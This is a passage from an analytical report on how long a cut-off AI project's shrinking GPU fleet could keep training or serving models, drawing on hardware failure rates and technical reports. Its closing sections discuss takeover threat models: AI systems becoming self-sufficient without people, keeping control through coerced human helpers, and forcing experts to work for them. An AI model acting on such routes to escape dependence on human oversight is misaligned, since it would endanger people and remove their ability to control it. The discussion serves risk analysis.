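| 5 years | 4.9 years | 5.0 years |

With a power supply that lasts five years on average, it hardly matters that serving could have continued for 46.

Recent reports suggest that the equipment around the chips can wear out quickly. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) draws on interviews with more than three dozen power experts. Some operators have had to replace the batteries that smooth out power swings after only months or even weeks. One unnamed source said gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis developed cracks, and the head of a fuel-cell company described similar damage at smaller sites in Britain. The head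 of a safety-testing company warned that cracked or worn parts can also cause electrical arcs that may damage the chips. These accounts show that the problems occur, but not how often.

A person who finances data centres says some sites are available only about 80% of the time. At such a site, a year-long run would need 50,000 chips instead of 40,000, and training would end after 14 years instead of 18, even without counting the time to restart the job after each outage.

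Malik reports that the synchronised power swings of training strain the power supply most. Training may therefore wear out equipment that serving will need later. Operators can keep the load steady by making the chips do pointless calculations, but this wastes electricity. A project that cared most about keeping its existing models available might do better to stop training while its generators and batteries were still in good condition.

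A partial power failure also harms training more than serving. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so 40,000 chips use 28 megawatts, 10,000 use 7 megawatts and a 16-chip replica uses about 11 kilowatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. A project that lost nine-tenths of its power could not finish the training run within a year, but it could still run a substantial serving fleet.

### Whether the hardware would stop within weeks or months

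In an online forum debate about whether an AI system could survive without people, one participant claimed that robots and solar-powered chips would stop working within weeks or months without the surrounding economy. Another objected that solar panels last for 30 years and GPUs reportedly for decades. The first then argued more narrowly that power grids would collapse within days and generators would soon break down, but later accepted that an AI system with its own solar panels could keep going and slowly rebuild what it needed.

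The claim is wrong about how fast the chips themselves fail. For 100,000 chips to fall below 40,000 in six months, the permanent-loss rate would have to be about 1.8 per chip-year, nearly eight times Titan's rate at the height of its failures. For only 16 to remain, the rate would have to be about 17.5, an average chip life of three weeks. Even at the 30% annual rate in *GATE*, 86% of the chips would still work after six months. The reply that GPUs last for decades is unproven, since Titan's record covers less than seven years, but the claim is wrong even if GPUs don't last that long.

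The claim is much stronger for power. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that current AI systems depend on an external grid whose power plants need human operators. Without that grid, a data centre that relied on it would stop when its backup fuel ran out, with nearly all its chips intact. Some of the batteries that Malik describes do last only "weeks or months", at least under the strain of training.

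How much of the economy must survive depends on what the AI system has to do. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about when AI systems could maintain and expand themselves without people, which would include running mines, power plants and chip factories. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years, while Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. Lee argues that robots still break down too often, and that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, other people might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact.

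Keeping existing chips running is a much smaller task. An isolated project has people to do the repairs, so it does not need the robots that Lee doubts. His argument about chip factories still applies, because a few thousand staff could not recreate an industry whose practical knowledge is spread among far more people. Even if Cotra is right, the project would not have access to the robots, mines and factories she has in mind. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the project gets no new chips, but its supply of fuel and parts for generators, pumps and batteries needs a separate estimate.

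If the grid failed and the project had no large power station, the 28-megawatt training run would end when the fuel ran out. A 16-chip replica needs about 1/2,500 as much power, so it could run on solar panels and batteries for as long as the staff could keep them, the servers and some simple cooling working.

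## Judging what a project with a shrinking fleet could still train

A project that has lost too many chips to train a frontier model can often still do smaller training runs. A frontier run needs tens of thousands of chips working in sync, while fine-tuning an existing model may need only about a hundred. A shrinking fleet therefore becomes too small for different kinds of training at different times, possibly decades apart. If the project's software improves as fast as its chips fail, it may be able to continue some kinds of training for as long as it operates.

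### From a frontier run to fine-tuning

Pre-training builds a new model from raw text. Reinforcement learning improves an existing model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding success. Distillation trains one model to imitate another, and fine-tuning trains a model on a comparatively small set of examples.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Reflection AI built Beam, a mixture-of-experts model that has 501 billion weights and applies 23 billion of them to each token. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) covers a much smaller effort, which adapted a model to Indian languages. Together with Llama 3, they provide an example of each kind of training:

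| Kind of training | Example | Chips that must work in step | Total chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier pre-training | Llama 3: 16,384 H100s for at least 54 days | 16,384 | 885,000 or more |
| Pre-training a smaller model | Beam: 6,144 GB300s for 22 days | 6,144 | 135,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | Beam: about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks | Up to 1,920 | 294,000 |
| Distillation | Beam: merging two specialised versions | Enough to hold the new model | Perhaps 60,000 |
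| Fine-tuning | Indic model: 17,205 hours of H200 time, equal to 11 days on 64 chips | Enough to hold the model | 717 |

The order reflects how many chips must work in step, rather than how much computing the work takes. Beam's reinforcement learning used about twice as much chip time as its pre-training, but its synchronous part was less than a third the size of the pre-training job.

Llama 3 dates from 2024, and the year-long frontier run assumed earlier would take 14.6 million chip-days, more than a hundred times as many as Beam's pre-training. The chip-day counts are comparable even though the chips differ, because Reflection's GB300s averaged only 18% of their peak speed. At that rate, each GB300 did about as much useful work as the earlier estimate assumed for a slower H100.

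Beam's pre-training would take 135 days on 1,000 chips like Reflection's, and would still fit within a year on 369. A fleet that starts with 1,000 chips takes 20 years to shrink that far if it loses 5% a year, or 11 years if it loses 9%. A project of this size could never have trained a frontier model, so if frontier runs were the standard, it would have counted as unable to train even on its first day.

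Developers already use old chips to train smaller models. Epoch AI found that no chip design since NVIDIA's V100 had trained a top-ten model more than 4.5 years after the chip's release, but one had trained a less demanding notable model after 6.5 years. Those developers could buy newer chips, so neither figure shows how long the old ones could have kept training models.

Beam's pre-training also shows how much interruptions can slow a run. It stopped 103 times in 20.2 days, or once every 4.7 hours. That is 0.30 stops per chip-year, at the top of the usual range. The median restart took 9.7 minutes, which should have left a goodput of 97%, but *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 77%. Some of the difference came from repeated work and from 1.7 days when the cluster was used for other things. After each restart, the chips also took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of full speed, a loss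 that goodput does not include.

Reflection raised goodput to 92% for the last fifth of the training steps, mainly by detecting faults better and changing how often it saved checkpoints. An isolated project whose engineers have never run a job of this size should plan for much less than the 97% estimated earlier for 10,000 chips.

### Reinforcement learning as a mixture of serving and training

A reinforcement learning job contains a serving fleet and a smaller training job. In Reflection's system, they work together as follows:

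1. Rollout workers, which are ordinary serving replicas, attempt tasks such as fixing a bug. Many attempts use a sandbox, a sealed-off environment in which the model can run programs.
2. Automatic tests score each attempt. For some tasks, a second model then reviews the attempts that passed.
3. The trainer, a synchronous group of chips, collects a batch of scored attempts and adjusts the weights to make success more likely.
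4. The workers fetch the new weights and carry on. They don't wait for one another, so a long attempt may begin with one version of the weights and end with another.

Most of the chips generate attempts. At its largest, Beam's job had 8,576 chips for generation and 1,920 for the trainer. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of models, reports using 20 servers for generation and eight to train a model with 32 billion weights. The trainer still spent 75% of its time waiting for attempts. The report estimates that generation used five times as much computing as training, but the server counts and waiting time imply ten times as much. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes a small group of training servers and a larger group for generation.

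In some systems, the same chips alternate between generating attempts and updating the weights. Generation takes up to 83% of the time in these systems according to *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025), and up to 73% according to measurements in *RLBoost* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

Because the workers are independent, most chip failures don't stop the job. At Llama 3's interruption rate, Beam's 10,496 chips would have a failure every 4.9 hours, but a failure would hit the trainer only about every 27 hours. When a worker fails, Reflection's system replaces it while the rest of the job continues. The job lost only about 7% of the groups of attempts in one batch when a fault took down several 72-chip racks at once.

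Sheng and colleagues tested a worker failure on 128 chips by killing a server that held two of the 16 replicas generating attempts. Training continued at the same speed or slightly more slowly, and generation recovered after about 252 seconds, once a new server was ready. A project with no new server would still have 14 replicas and would generate attempts at seven-eighths of the original rate.

A failure in the trainer is more serious because all the trainer's chips have to restart if one of its servers fails (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025, *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training*). ByteDance's ByteRobust would also restart the workers and discard their unfinished attempts. Chen and colleagues built a system that restarts only the trainer and replaces its broken server with one taken from the workers.

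The tests ran both systems on 128 chips and killed the trainer once every ten steps, far more often than it would fail in practice. On a mathematics task, the new system was productive more than 80% of the time, compared with 60% for ByteRobust, and across the tests it finished 8% to 17% sooner. The 60% figure overstates ByteRobust's productive time because it includes repeated attempts.

Chen and colleagues also cite weekly rates of 30 failures per thousand machines in pre-training and 2.2 in serving, a 14-fold difference. The figures come from different clusters, and the totals given with them make sense only if "machines" means chips. The pre-training rate would then be about 1.6 failures per chip per year, at least five times what large operators usually report. The 14-fold difference is therefore weak evidence that training itself makes hardware fail more often.

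Sandboxes are a weak point specific to reinforcement learning. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced sandbox faults with a probability of 0.5% and found that they affected about 9% of attempts. The series formula gives the same figure if each attempt has about 19 steps and any step can fail (1 − 0.995¹⁹ ≈ 9%). Some faults also mislead the model. In one example, the sandbox ran out of memory, and the model mistook the error message for part of the bug it was meant to fix.

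The remedy saves the sandbox's files and running programs together with the text generated so far, usually while the model is writing its next response. Sandboxes run mainly on ordinary processors, so an isolated project that wants to keep using reinforcement learning must maintain the servers that run them as well as its AI chips.

### Using damaged and scattered chips

Generating attempts is a good use for chips that a synchronous job can't use. Wu and colleagues kept the synchronous trainer on reserved chips and ran the workers that generate attempts on cloud machines that the provider could take back at any moment. Their system saves each attempt token by token, so another worker can continue it if a machine is lost. Training was 1.5 to 2 times as fast with the extra machines as on the reserved chips alone.

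*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training run in which the workers could be consumer-grade GPUs of different speeds in different places, and separate validators checked their output. An isolated project could likewise use servers that had lost their fast network links, or chips too slow for the trainer, as workers.

The project can also move chips from the workers to the trainer as the fleet shrinks. At a loss rate of 5% a year, Beam's 10,496 chips would fall by half in 14 years. The project could still keep 1,920 chips in the trainer, which would leave 3,328 to generate attempts. If generation sets the pace, the four-week job would then take about ten weeks. Moving chips this way would require the workers and trainer to use the same kind of chip in the same building, and technicians might have to rebuild damaged racks.

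The project could also stop early. Reinforcement learning starts from a model that already works, and Reflection found that its model kept improving as training used more computing. A job a quarter as long would therefore probably still improve the model, though by less.

### Distillation and fine-tuning on a small fleet

Distillation can use almost the same system as reinforcement learning. Reflection had trained two specialised models, one for reasoning and computer tasks and one for conversation and safety, and wanted to combine their strengths in a single model. The new model, called the student, generated 4,096 attempts per step. For every token, one of the two specialised models acted as the teacher and supplied its probabilities for what should come next. The trainer adjusted the student to match those probabilities, so nobody had to score the attempts.

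The student scored 40.2 on a difficult programming test, compared with 43.4 for the teacher, but slightly outscored the teacher on several other tests. Reflection's main reinforcement learning jobs produced more than 80 million of the campaign's 100 million or so attempts. Distillation and trial runs made up the other fifth or so, and the rough figure of 60,000 chip-days is based on that share.

Distillation would appeal to a shrinking project mainly because it can produce a smaller model that fits on fewer chips. Beam is only indirect evidence for this, because its student was a full-size model. The project also has to run the teacher while it trains the student, so it should make its smaller models while it still has plenty of chips.

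A very small fleet could still fine-tune an existing model or adapt it in other ways. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports that continuing a model's pre-training on new text took about 35,000 chip-hours, fine-tuning it took 17,205, and the final reinforcement learning run took 763. On 64 chips, the continued pre-training would take about 23 days. These figures leave out tests, failed runs and discarded versions, so the project used more compute in total.

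Memory determines the fewest chips a project needs for training. At 16 bytes per weight, adjusting all of Beam's weights would need about 100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, plus room for the text. Serving Beam at one byte per weight would need only one eight-chip server. Freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones takes far less memory, so a project could still teach its model a new format or a narrow skill with little more hardware than it needs to answer requests.

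### Efficiency gains against attrition

So far, these estimates assume that training a model of a given ability always takes the same amount of computing. Ho and colleagues (December 2025) estimate that the amount falls about threefold a year or more, though with wide uncertainty. If it falls by a factor A each year and the project loses chips at rate λ, the time to train a model as good as the original changes after t years by a factor of

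e^(λt)/Aᵗ.

Efficiency gains offset hardware losses when A = e^λ. A loss rate of 5% requires an improvement of about 5% a year, and 9% requires about 9%, both far smaller than a threefold gain. The table gives the training time after five years as a share of the original.

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Losing 5% of chips a year | Losing 9% of chips a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128% | 157% |
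| 1.12-fold | 74% | 91% |
| 1.7-fold | 8% | 10% |
| Threefold | 0.5% | 0.6% |

A gain of 1.12-fold a year compounds to threefold over ten years, so a project progressing at only a tenth of the estimated speed would still stay ahead of a 9% annual loss rate.

Ordinary engineering can provide some of this. On Beam, the fixes that raised goodput from 73% to 92% increased the work done per chip by 26%, enough to offset more than four and a half years of losses at 5% a year. Replacing one routine that was blocking communication shortened each training step by 10%, enough to offset another two years. The chips still reached at most 21% of their peak speed, so there was room for more improvement. Each fix gives a one-time gain, and a project that starts with well-tuned software has fewer left to find.

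The threefold rate, however, comes from an industry in which more researchers were running more experiments on more chips each year, while an isolated project would have fewer chips each year. Some new methods might also save computing only on runs too large for it to run. If the project were cut off only from new hardware, it could still read other people's research, but methods designed for newer chips might not help. Reflection, for example, chose the dimensions of part of Beam's network to suit the software available for its chips.

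Experiments also take chips away from the main run. If half the fleet ran experiments, every figure in the table would double. After five years at a 5% loss rate, training the old model would then take 148% of the original time with a 1.12-fold yearly gain, and 16% with a 1.7-fold gain. With the smaller gain, the training time would take about 11 years to fall below its original level. Most experiments can use small groups of chips that fail separately, so attrition would disrupt them less than it disrupts a large run.

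Efficiency gains would not keep the project level with outside rivals, which would have the same gains or better ones and could also buy hardware. If both started with the same amount of computing and rivals doubled theirs each year, then after five years rivals would have 32 times the starting amount and the project would have 78% of it, a 41-fold gap that equal efficiency gains would not narrow. The project could therefore probably recreate its old model, but efficiency gains give little reason to expect that it could compete with new models elsewhere.

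### What a project keeps if it only runs its models

A project might stop training because it has lost the engineers who understand the software, or because it wants to spare its generators. It would still have a large supply of labour. The workers in Beam's reinforcement learning campaign made more than 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks, or about 3.6 million a day. Those tasks had known ways to check the result, so the number is weak evidence of how much original research the same chips could do. But plenty of useful work is also easy to check, including writing faster serving code, diagnosing faults and planning how to move good chips between servers.

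Using the models to make the fleet more efficient would be especially valuable. If the fleet lost 5% of its hardware each year, making its serving software about 5% faster each year would keep total output steady. The models could also collect solutions that pass automatic tests, which staff could put in later prompts or save as training data in case training became possible again.

The models' own knowledge would stop at their last training date. Staff could add newer documents to a prompt, but the chips would have to process them and hold them in memory for every request that used them. The models also couldn't build up skill from experience. In a January 2026 post, Cotra listed learning on the job and flexible long-term memory among the core abilities where AI agents still lagged behind people, and argued that this explained their lower success on long, open-ended projects. A shared archive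 of notes would help with memory, but it wouldn't make the models themselves more capable.

Some other flaws, such as a dangerous habit or a blind spot, would be harder to work around. Staff could give the model instructions or filter its answers, but without fine-tuning they couldn't train the problem away. Even a small remaining ability to fine-tune would therefore be worth protecting.

### Running without replacing

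Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with their supporting infrastructure, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To avoid shutting down, the systems would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace their hardware. At first they might grow by distilling themselves into smaller models or making their code more efficient, but she expects them to run out of these improvements and need more chips.

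A fleet that runs without replacing its chips doesn't meet this definition, but it could still operate for years. Cotra also thinks AI systems might take over the world and keep control while depending on people for important physical work. On that view, an AI system's need for new chips doesn't guarantee that people are safe from it.

In a debate with Lee, Cotra guesses that a population of AI systems needs tens of millions of people today. She wants to track the number because if it fell to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced or willing helpers might be enough. Lee thinks thousands would be far too few, since mining, logging and cable repair happen in many places and need people at each one. Both are counting the people needed to sustain and expand the whole system, not just to keep existing chips running.

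Lee thinks rebuilding the chip industry without its experts might take decades, so a fleet might have to last that long. If rebuilding took 20 years, a fleet of 100,000 chips losing 5% a year would shrink to about 37,000. That is slightly too few for the year-long frontier training run but plenty for serving models.

AI Impacts argues that an AI system that killed everyone would also doom itself, because nobody would be left to run the power grid or make new chips. The system could first try to learn every skill in the supply chain, but the post argues that people would notice this more easily than deception about its goals. It might instead force the necessary experts to work for it, which would be difficult because they are spread around the world.

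The post gives GPUs a lifetime of about five to seven years. If that is an average and chips fail at a constant rate, a fleet of 100,000 could keep doing year-long frontier training runs for about 5 to 6 years. It could keep serving models for about 12 to 16 years, by which time a tenth of its chips would be left. If most of the chips instead failed at around the same age, training and serving would end at almost the same time. A commenter objected that the useful question is how long an AI system would need people, and that the post overlooks obvious ways to reduce the problem. Examples include running the chips more slowly, moving good parts between machines, and answering fewer requests.

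Cotra, Lee and AI Impacts don't address whether an AI system without new chips would lose the ability to train before it lost the ability to run. Cotra's definition of a self-sufficient population doesn't require training, since copying a finished model takes only enough chips to run it. She expects such a population to train much more capable systems, but deliberately leaves this out of the definition.

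The omission affects one of Cotra's replies to Lee. He doubts that AI systems would have the unwritten knowledge of chip-factory workers. She answers that developers might already have taught it to them through reinforcement learning, or that the systems might be intelligent enough to work it out from textbooks and trial and error. If the systems hadn't learned it before they were cut off, a fleet that could still do some reinforcement learning could be used to train them in those skills through practice. If the fleet could only run models, they would have to rely on what they could work out from textbooks, notes and their own failed attempts.
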